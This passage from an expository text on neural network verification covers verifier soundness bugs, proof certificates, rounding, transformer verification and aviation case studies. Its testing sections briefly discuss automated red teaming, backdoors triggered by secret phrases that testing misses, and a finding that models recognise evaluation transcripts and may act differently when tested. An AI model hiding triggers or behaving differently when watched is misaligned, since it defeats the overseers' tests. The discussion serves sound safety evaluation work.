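Verifiers also contain ordinary programming mistakes, which are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer to most verification questions. In the yearly competition, the organisers can identify a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the question was built to have a known answer.

The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of questions with known answers. Edoardo Manino generated 50 logical formulas that can be satisfied and 50 that cannot, then turned each into a network, much as the hardness proofs in the section on exact solvers do. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

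*SoundnessBench* (2024) uses planted counterexamples instead. Its networks are trained to give wrong answers on a few chosen inputs and correct answers on most others, so that attacks are unlikely to find the planted inputs. Any verifier that claims to prove a property with a planted counterexample must be wrong. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples and exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers. The verifier ACT includes another check, which runs the network on sample inputs and looks for values outside the computed bounds. Any such value reveals a mistake in the verifier.

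The table shows how many incorrect results the organisers counted in the regular track of the competition. For 2025 they counted twice, first requiring a counterexample to break the property exactly, then allowing it to miss by up to 10⁻⁶.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
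| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

The tolerance added 433 errors in 2025, all of them verdicts of "proved". It allows more counterexamples to be accepted, and each one can cause another tool's proof to be scored as an error. Most of the added errors came from SobolBox, which only samples inputs. Some of the others may be correct proofs of properties that hold by less than 10⁻⁶.

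The 2026 figures are not comparable with those for 2025 because the questions, tools and rules all changed. The counts also include claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid, which explains Agate's total. A count of 94 or 58 therefore does not mean 94 or 58 false proofs.

### When a counterexample counts

The organisers counted twice in 2025 because they had found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Allowing a tolerance solves this problem but can admit counterexamples to true properties. For the small network f from the first section, the property f ≤ 1 is true when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, the point (1.0001, 0) becomes a valid counterexample, because f is 1.0001 there.

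In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran the network on each submitted input with fixed versions of the software and checked the output. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct. If it only came within 10⁻⁴ of violating the property, the tool still got full points, but the organisers did not count the result against a tool that had reported a proof. Under this rule, a tool that submitted (1, 0) as a counterexample to f ≤ 1 and a tool that reported a proof of f ≤ 1 would both score.

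Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The fixed software also rounds its results, so the verdict on a borderline case still depends on the details of one implementation.

### Certificates for impossible cases

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" usually comes with no evidence. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) notes that leading verifiers have about 20,000 lines of code, far too many to inspect with confidence. Developers of SAT solvers had the same problem, and they made the solvers write out a proof for a small, separate program to check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) did this for Marabou.

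The small network shows how it works. Call the outputs of its two ReLUs h1 and h2 and the final output y. The specification is f ≤ 1.5, so a counterexample would need y to exceed 1.5. Three equations describe the network when both ReLUs are on:

- y = h1 + h2 − x1
- h1 = x1 + x2
- h2 = x1 − x2

Adding the equations and cancelling gives y = x1. Since x1 is at most 1, y cannot exceed 1.5, so this case contains no counterexample. The certificate for the case is the list of multipliers applied to the equations, here 1, 1 and 1. When a ReLU is off, its output is 0 and its equation gets the multiplier 0.

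| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1, 1, 1 | y = x1 |
| On | Off | 1, 1, 0 | y = x2 |
| Off | On | 1, 0, 1 | y = −x2 |
| Off | Off | 1, 0, 0 | y = −x1 |

A theorem called Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations, with limits on the variables, has no solution. Finding them can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

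The full proof is a tree of cases. The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right network and property, that every split covers both cases of a ReLU, and that the multipliers in every final case lead to a contradiction. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose its splits.

Marabou also tightens the limits on its variables thousands of times during a search, and saving a proof of each step would use too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two lists of multipliers for each variable, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit, and update them as the limits change. Some limits follow from the shape of the ReLU and not from any equation, so the proof records them as lemmas, along with the rule that justifies them.

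Lemmas can shorten a proof. Isac and colleagues ask whether the network y = ReLU(−2·ReLU(x1 − x2)) can output a value between 0.25 and 0.5, and their proof that it cannot has three final cases. The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one never receives a positive input and y is always 0. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), which is about shrinking very large proofs, records this as a lemma, and the proof then needs no case splits.

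### The size of proofs and the work of checking them

Isac and colleagues tested their method on four properties of the 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Marabou proved 113 of the 180 network-property combinations, and producing the proofs added 5.7% to its running time on average. Checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. They had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown compared with the full tool was probably larger. The proofs also did not cover the step in which Marabou simplifies the problem before starting its search.

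The proofs had 1.46 million final cases, or about 13,000 per proof on average. Each case needs a multiplier for every equation, and these networks have at least 300 equations. At 8 bytes per number, storing every multiplier would take about 30 megabytes for an average proof.

The checker rejected 77 of the 1.46 million cases, all from 16 of the 113 proofs. An SMT solver then showed that all 77 were impossible, taking under 20 seconds for each, so Marabou's verdicts were right and only the certificates were faulty. Isac and colleagues suggest generally using a fast verifier for most of the work and a slower, more precise solver for the few cases that fail the check.

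Some proofs will always be too long to write down in this form. For the sum of 30 copies of f from the section on branch and bound, the tree would need at least a billion final cases. If every true property had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt.

The checker is also a program, so it may contain bugs. The original checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the new checker correct.

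### Why GPU verifiers were slow to produce proofs

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) described Marabou as the only known verifier that produced proofs, although GPU verifiers had become much faster. Marabou's solver uses the simplex method, which builds new equations by combining old ones, so it can easily record the multipliers used. GPU verifiers rely on bound propagation, and the proof format had no rules for its straight-line bounds.

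Memory is another obstacle. A network with 10,000 ReLUs has at least 20,000 variables, counting the input and output of each ReLU, and at least 10,000 equations. Storing two lists of multipliers per variable, with one multiplier per equation in each list, would take at least 400 million numbers for a single case, and a GPU verifier works on thousands of cases at once.

Duong and colleagues avoided both obstacles by leaving the multipliers out. Their proof lists only the final cases, each described by which ReLUs are on and which are off. For the small network, this takes four short lines. Any verifier that splits ReLUs already has this information, and the team adapted two verifiers to write it out. A checker of about 800 lines confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then solves each one again with Gurobi.

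They tested this on 400 problems with 16 networks, the largest of which had several thousand neurons and millions of parameters. It significantly outperformed earlier proof checkers and worked with proofs from different verifiers. The proofs are much smaller than Marabou's, but checking them takes more computation, because the checker has to solve each case rather than just add up equations. Users also have to trust Gurobi, which uses floating-point arithmetic and was one of the three solvers that gave wrong answers in Zombori and colleagues' experiment. Duong and colleagues suggest running several solvers to guard against errors in any one of them.

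No tool has to supply proofs in the yearly competition. Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal.

### The price of sound rounding

The certificates above concern the network in exact arithmetic, so even a perfect checker would not catch a failure that rounding causes in the deployed network. A verifier can cover the deployed network by adding the largest possible rounding error to its bounds. *TAO* (2025) derives the standard formula for this error. For a sum of n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, it is about

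(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of the numbers' sizes)

For 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, the error can be as large as 0.06. A sound verifier would have to widen the limits of every such neuron by this much, and the extra width grows from layer to layer, as the slack from relaxation does. Real errors are usually far smaller because many cancel out. *TAO* also gives a limit that holds with high probability, but this does not protect against a network designed to make the errors add up.

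Jia and Rinard discuss several remedies:

- **A safety margin.** A user could verify a network for changes of up to 0.1 and claim robustness only up to 0.09999. This gives no guarantee, because a designer can scale up the effect of rounding.
- **Exact arithmetic.** A solver that uses fractions makes no rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard expected it to be too slow. The network itself would also have to run in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of offered.
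- **Careful rounding.** A verifier can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This takes less computation than exact arithmetic, but the result holds only for particular ways of running the network. Switching to a faster method or a less precise chip can invalidate it.
- **Coarser numbers.** If all weights and all neuron values are multiples of 1/64, every product is a multiple of 1/4,096. As long as the rounding error in a sum is less than half of that, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact result. The verifier and the network then agree completely, but the network has to be trained to work with these coarse values.

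Careful rounding is also harder to combine with GPU speed. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU, and its entry in the 2026 competition ran on a machine with a GPU. The Szeged project has built two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for changes in the order of additions.

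## From 2021: transformers and language models

Language models use a network design called the transformer, which multiplies uncertain quantities, divides by them and takes exponentials. Verifiers can bound all of these operations, but only loosely. The vision transformers that the 2026 verification competition used to test robustness had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Kimi K2, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 14 million times as many. Developers therefore rely on testing to learn how such models behave.

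### What attention adds

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. In each layer, a step called attention lets tokens collect information from one another:

1. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value.
2. To decide how much token i should take from token j, it multiplies i's query by j's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is a score.
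3. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of a token with score a is e^a divided by the sum of e^a over all the tokens.
4. Token i's new numbers are the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

In an ordinary layer, one factor in each product is a fixed weight. In steps 2 and 4, both factors depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound the product of two uncertain numbers.

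Suppose x and y each lie between 0 and 2. Then x and 2 − y are never negative, so x(2 − y) ≥ 0, which rearranges to xy ≤ 2x. Similar products give three more limits:

xy ≤ 2y, xy ≥ 0, xy ≥ 2x + 2y − 4

Each limit is a flat plane above or below the curved surface xy. Bound propagation can carry these planes back towards the input, as it does with the lines around a ReLU. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier tool, POPQORN, that used planes similarly for recurrent networks, an older design for processing text.

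Let x = 1 + t and y = 1 − t, where t lies between −1 and 1. The product is 1 − t², which never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 × 2 = 4. Averaging the two upper planes gives xy ≤ x + y, which equals 2 because t cancels. The planes preserve part of the relationship between x and y, but their bound is still 1 too high at t = 0.

Softmax causes a different loss of precision. Suppose a verifier has found that one token's weight lies between 0.45 and 0.7, a second token's between 0.2 and 0.45, and a third's between 0.15 and 0.3. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal, so a verifier that bounds each weight on its own cannot prove that the first token always has the largest weight. It always does, because the weights add up to 1 and the second can be at most 1 − 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.4.

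Ordinary zonotopes are not expressive enough to handle softmax precisely, according to *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025). Adding linear constraints and yes-or-no variables helps, but existing methods then need a mixed-integer solver, whose running time can grow exponentially. Several projects in 2026 worked on tighter bounds for attention, including *Vertex-Softmax* and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds with adjustable parameters. These were tighter than the best earlier bounds, and the advantage grew with network depth.

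Transformers also normalise each token's numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If the verifier can only establish that the standard deviation lies between 0.1 and 2, dividing by it could multiply an error by 10. The errors then pass to the next layer, which also has products and a softmax.

### What verifiers have proved

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues at ETH Zurich published DeepT, an early verifier for transformers, in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021). It extends zonotopes with rules for products and softmax. On average, it certified input changes 28 times as large as the best earlier method could. It also proved that replacing words in long texts with listed synonyms could not change a classifier's answer.

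Branch and bound, which splits a problem until the bounds are tight enough, originally relied on the two straight pieces of the ReLU. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended it to curved functions with a method called GenBaB, now part of α,β-CROWN. In the example above, splitting the range of x at 1 lowers the bound from 2 to 4/3. The best place to split a curved function is not always obvious, so GenBaB computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. Unlike a ReLU, which becomes linear after one split, a product stays curved however small the pieces are, so the search may never end if a property holds by a tiny margin.

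The α,β-CROWN team built the competition's transformer benchmark from this work. Its two networks sort small colour photographs into ten classes and are right about 60% of the time. They cut each image into 4 or 16 patches, which play the part of tokens. The team kept the networks shallow and narrow because larger ones are hard to verify, and replaced the usual normalisation with a version that is easier to bound. Each of the 200 questions asks whether changing every colour value by up to 1/255 can change the label, with a limit of 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report these results for 2026:

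| Tool | Properties reported as proved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's score is hard to interpret. It took about a second per question, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not settle. The benchmark leaves out images for which a strong attack had found a counterexample, so a program that answered "proved" every time would also have scored 200. The benchmark's developers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT had ten results counted as incorrect on two other benchmarks, but that does not show that its answers here were wrong. Checkable proofs, which the competition does not yet require, would settle whether they were right.

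Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied bounds to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They checked whether the most likely next token would stay the same when the embeddings changed by up to 0.002. They certified this for 45 of 50 inputs when they compared that token with the others in the top 20, and for 20 of 50 when they compared it with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

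Their method keeps each product of query and key exact, as a polynomial in the symbols that stand for the input changes. It approximates all the earlier layers with a single linear function, because carrying zonotopes from layer to layer produced too many symbols and certified nothing in GPT-2's second layer. They estimate the error of this approximation from random samples and double it for safety, so the results for the whole network are not strict proofs. Attacks on 150 inputs to GPT-2 and a much smaller model, each at three sizes of change, found no counterexample to a certificate.

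The gap between proof and attack results widened with size. The table shows how often each method certified that a token's largest attention weight stays on the same token.

| Where | Interval bounds | CROWN | Zhang and colleagues | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 52.3% | 43.5% | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 26.9% | 0.2% | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 10.7% | 0.8% | 41.1% | 90.9% |

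The last row covers a network of 355 million parameters, with changes half as large as those in the other rows. Each input took about 45 minutes. The second-layer tests used inputs of only eight tokens.

Memory also limits verification, because standard bound-propagation software keeps all the weights and bounds on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split the weights and bounds across several GPUs using techniques from large-model training. This lets larger networks fit in memory but does not tighten the bounds.

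### Text is discrete, and nobody can write the specification

Unlike an image, text cannot change by a tiny amount, because the smallest possible change is one token. Zhang and colleagues allowed the embeddings to change by only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no other sentence. Covering even one replaced word would take a region 14 to 33 times as wide, and the bounds would be far looser.

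DeepT's synonym proofs avoid this by starting from a list of allowed words. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four synonyms, there are 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion. The verifier encloses the five embeddings at each position in one region and covers all the versions with a single calculation. This works only if the sentence stays the same length. Adding or deleting a word shifts every later word to a new position, and rewording a sentence usually changes its length.

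Local robustness is also of little use for judging a model that writes text. The property fails if a small change to a prompt turns "large" into "big" in the answer, even though the answer is no worse, and it holds if the model gives the same dangerous instructions for every similar prompt. Developers want answers to be true and harmless, but nobody has a formula that defines either in terms of tokens.

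The model also runs once per token and reads its own earlier output each time, so generating a 500-token answer is a closed loop of 500 steps. Even with a formula, the verifier would have the same problem that makes it fail on much smaller controllers.

### Proofs about smaller targets

One response is to verify a small network that filters the inputs to a large one. The competition's sentence-classification benchmark, safeNLP, contains two such filters. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, which European law requires chatbots to answer honestly, and the other recognises medical queries, where bad advice could do harm.

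For each sentence that a filter should recognise, the benchmark uses variants made by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the sentence. The verifier has to prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing the lists of numbers that represent these variants. In 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662.

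Many of those counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence. If two variants lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which perhaps no text produces. A new wording can also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. And a proof about the filter does not cover what the large model writes after a question gets through.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers, offers other targets for verification. Attention heads are separate copies of the attention step, and earlier researchers had identified two in GPT-2 small as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. For all 60, they could certify that changes of up to 0.0005 to the embeddings would not move one head's strongest attention to a different token. For the other head, they could certify this for only one sentence.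 Testing only the unaltered sentences would not have revealed a difference this large.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each network was trained to return the largest number in a short list. There are 64^4, or 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so a computer can run the network on all of them and report its exact accuracy. There are about 10^18 possible lists of ten, which makes proof by exhaustive testing impractical.

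A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works. Attention puts most weight on the largest number in the list, and the rest of the network copies that number to the output. A proof can bound the error in each step separately, for example by checking combinations of three numbers at a time. There are only 64^3, or 262,144, such combinations, however long the list is. But the proof must then allow for the worst errors all happening together, which may never occur.

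Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of building a proof on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs gave looser limits on accuracy, but a more faithful explanation of the network gave tighter ones. The main obstacle was small residual values in the weights with no visible pattern. A short proof cannot describe each one, so it must allow for the case where they all push towards a wrong answer, and this allowance grows as they pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues point out that the proofs also depend on properties that people worked out by hand for one small network.

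### Estimating how often a rare answer occurs

Developers check language models in use by testing rather than by the proofs used for small networks. If 10,000 random prompts produce no dangerous answer, the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, by the same calculation used for crash rates. On a service that handles a billion prompts a day, a rate near that limit would still mean about 300,000 dangerous answers daily.

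A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so a tester can calculate the probability of one exact answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻¹⁰, which would take tens of billions of runs to measure by random sampling. But dangerous instructions can be worded in countless ways, and this calculation covers one wording at a time.

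Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways of estimating how often a small transformer produces a particular rare token on random inputs. One is importance sampling, and the other fits a simple distribution to the network's internal values and extrapolates to the rare cases. Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two, and both beat plain sampling. Both methods need a precise description of the input distribution, which nobody has for real users' prompts.

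Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to the scale of deployment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Most prompts have a p near zero, so the risk comes from the few highest values. They plot −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. For the highest values of p, the plot is close to a straight line, which they extend to prompts rarer than any in the test.

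This invented example uses 10,000 test prompts. The first two rows come from the test, and the rest are extrapolated along the straight line. On this scale, a straight line means that the exponent of p is multiplied by the same factor, here two-thirds (from −6 to −4), each time the prompts become ten times rarer.

| Share of prompts | Probability of the behaviour is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% |
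| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 16% |

Running each of the 10,000 prompts once would give about a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour. Ten million prompts of the same kind would produce it about ten times, and the worst prompt among them would trigger it in about one in six attempts.

Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they tested. The method depends on the trend staying linear beyond the tested range and on real prompts resembling the test prompts. It would miss bad behaviour triggered by a secret phrase, because responses to ordinary prompts would not reveal that the phrase exists. Attackers who keep rewording a request until it works also make real prompts less like the test prompts.

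### Testing models with other models

Developers increasingly use language models to write test prompts and judge the answers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and used a classifier to detect offensive replies, finding tens of thousands. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, tests models in longer conversations. A person describes a situation in a sentence or two, an auditor model acts it out with the model under test, including simulated tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic ran it on 14 models with 111 such descriptions.

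This is falsification, with the judge's instructions used in place of the missing specification. The judge misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million answers, it flags 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. People then have to read the flagged answers for the measured rate of harmful answers to mean anything.

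The auditor can also provoke only the failures that its instructions describe or that it can come up with itself. If the auditor and the judge come from the same developer as the model under test, they may share that model's blind spots. A model may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Driving software tested in simulation has this problem only if it has learned to recognise the simulator.

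### What large evaluations cost

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, spent $2,767 running OpenAI's o1 through seven benchmarks, TechCrunch reported in April 2025. The same tests cost $109 for GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before answering. Most of the difference comes from o1's higher price per token and its longer reasoning, since it produced about eight times as many tokens.

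Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, cost more to test. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than one run in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs without a failure and cost about $55,000. Showing that it fails in fewer than one in a million would cost about $5.5 million for each kind of failure, and the runs would have to be repeated for each model and each new version of it.

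Formal verification has a smaller version of the same problem. The time limits in the 2026 competition add up to 147.5 hours per tool, and Ladner and colleagues cite the high cost of rented machines as a reason for publishing their test platform, so that teams can try their tools on their own servers first. Verification gives answers that cover every allowed input to a small network. Spending more on tests of language models and agents gives a more precise failure rate for the prompts and tasks in the test, but extra runs cannot reveal a failure that those prompts and tasks cannot trigger.

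## From 2020: use in aviation and road vehicles

Aircraft makers already use proofs on ordinary flight software. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), Airbus replaced tests of individual program units with proofs, beginning with the A400M, A380 and A350. Engineers at Dassault Aviation estimated that proving the robustness of their flight software saved about one person-month per release. Such proofs show that code meets written requirements. A neural network's code is easy to check this way because it only multiplies, adds and applies simple functions, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and nobody writes requirements for individual weights. Companies have therefore had to test the whole system or prove properties of the network's outputs.

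### An aircraft that follows the centreline

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing sends images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. A conventional controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

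In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI and Scenic to test TaxiNet in a flight simulator. They varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, so they gave it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and required it to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team could not guess the network's weak points in advance.

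The aircraft met the requirement in only 55% of about 4,000 random runs, and in 9% it left the runway. With failures this common, the team did not need a more sophisticated search. Plotting the results against each condition revealed three main causes:

- In the early morning, when the light was dim, the aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline.
- About 1,450 metres along the runway, another runway crosses it and hides the markings, and there the aircraft veered off.
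- On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture and confused the network. When the team switched off shadows in the simulator, the irregular results disappeared.

The team also replaced the network's estimates with the true distance and angle. The aircraft then passed the tests it had failed, so the fault was in the network, not the controller. The team trained new versions of the network on simulated scenes, using the same number of images as before.

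| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it strayed several metres from the centreline there and did worse than the other new versions elsewhere. In a separate experiment, the team continued training the second network with 20% more images. Extra images of random scenes raised its success rate from 82% to 85%, while extra images of only the crossing lowered it to 73%.

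Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system. TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy. Their paper does not give the computing time or the network's size, which matters less in testing than in a proof.

Verifiers have since handled a similar taxiing controller, but only with a second network in place of the camera. This network generates runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its angle and two values that vary the surroundings. The combined network, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, has 203,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that nine tools settled all 60 questions, proving 59 properties and finding one counterexample. The properties are that the controller's output stays close to a simple linear formula, which does not by itself show that the aircraft follows the centreline.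 The proofs also cover only images that the second network can generate. If those images never include the aircraft's shadow, the proofs do not rule out the failure that the Berkeley team found.

### A pedestrian on the test track

Members of the Berkeley group also worked with LG Electronics and a branch of the American Automobile Association to find out whether simulated failures happen with a real car. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, they fitted a Lincoln saloon with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. Three numbers set when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before stopping and how long they pause. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

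The team built a copy of the test site in a simulator and ran 1,294 tests, of which 2% were unsafe. They then repeated seven tests on the track, using a dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and far from unsafe tests | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the unsafe runs the car hit the dummy. Seven simulated tests picked at random would most likely have included no unsafe ones, so the simulator helped the team choose tests. Track testing takes a lot of work. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs, or roughly two and a half person-hours per run.

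Eight runs are too few to show how reliably simulated failures carry over to the track, and results often varied between runs of the same test. In one test, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. In another, it was 5.9 metres in simulation but 1.9 metres in one track run. Some of the variation arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. When the team replayed four track runs in the simulator, the simulated and real paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point, too much to transfer any guarantee from the simulator to the car.

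The recordings suggest why the car behaved unsafely. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. In another, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. It failed to detect the pedestrian for a second or more only in the run that ended in the collision. A proof about the perception network would therefore have been relevant to only one of the six unsafe runs. The team reported no changes to Apollo as a result.

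### The bearing network at Collins Aerospace

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, has supplied three networks that predict how long a mechanical part will last. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 sensor readings from a period of flight. An airline could use the predictions to service a part when it needs attention instead of at fixed intervals. Collins asks verifiers to check three kinds of property:

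- Robustness concerns the effect on the prediction when 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity concerns the direction in which the prediction moves when readings shift by 5% to 20%. For example, stronger signs of wear should not lengthen the predicted life.
- "If-then" properties require the prediction to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges.

In the 2026 competition, seven tools settled all 62 questions, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17, within time limits that averaged about six minutes per question. The sampling tool SobolBox also found all 17 counterexamples, so proof engines were needed only for the other 45. These networks are 5 to 20 times as large as those of ACAS Xu, but in each robustness question at most 16 of at least 400 readings change, which probably leaves most neurons stable.

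A second Collins benchmark has a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. Four tools answered all six of its questions, but every answer was a counterexample, so these results do not show whether the tools could prove anything about a network that large.

After studying the use of neural networks on aircraft with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a study with Collins Aerospace in 2023 on formal methods as evidence for certification. The study used a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings. EASA concluded that formal methods can help to show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended, which are among the objectives in its guidance, but that the tools need further development, especially to handle networks with many inputs. The bearing network supports maintenance on the ground, where engineers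 have time to check a doubtful prediction. Collins had a commercial interest in the study, since slides by Collins Aerospace (2023) list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among its goals.

Clavière, also of Collins, describes a way to bound a network's error on inputs it has never seen. The method repeatedly divides the input space into smaller pieces and applies formal verification. For example, if a verifier proves that the output stays between 4 and 5 on a piece where the right answer lies between 4.2 and 4.8, the error on that piece is at most 0.8. If the pieces cover the whole space, the largest of these bounds holds everywhere, with no statistical uncertainty. Clavière restricts the method to networks with few inputs, so it would not suit the bearing networks, which take at least 400.

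Airbus researchers have worked on surrogate networks, which imitate a slower calculation. In *Robustness Verification* (2024), Ducoffe gives the example of checking that the output stays between two limits when the inputs change by up to 5%. Another requirement is that the output rise or fall with certain inputs. Engineers can write such requirements because a surrogate imitates a known function.

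### What regulators and standards ask for

A "means of compliance" is a method that regulators accept for showing that a product meets a requirement. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) note that guidelines from certification and standards bodies, including EASA, recommend formal methods for this purpose.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in aviation in November 2025 and allowed three months for comments, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposed rules cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the requirements do not depend on a particular technology. A second proposal is due to connect them to existing aviation rules.

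In a 2026 paper for the heads of national aviation authorities, EASA lists the evidence it expects, including written requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing, performance monitoring, and controls on how data is collected and labelled. EASA does not require proofs in this list, though the 2023 study shows that it is open to them.

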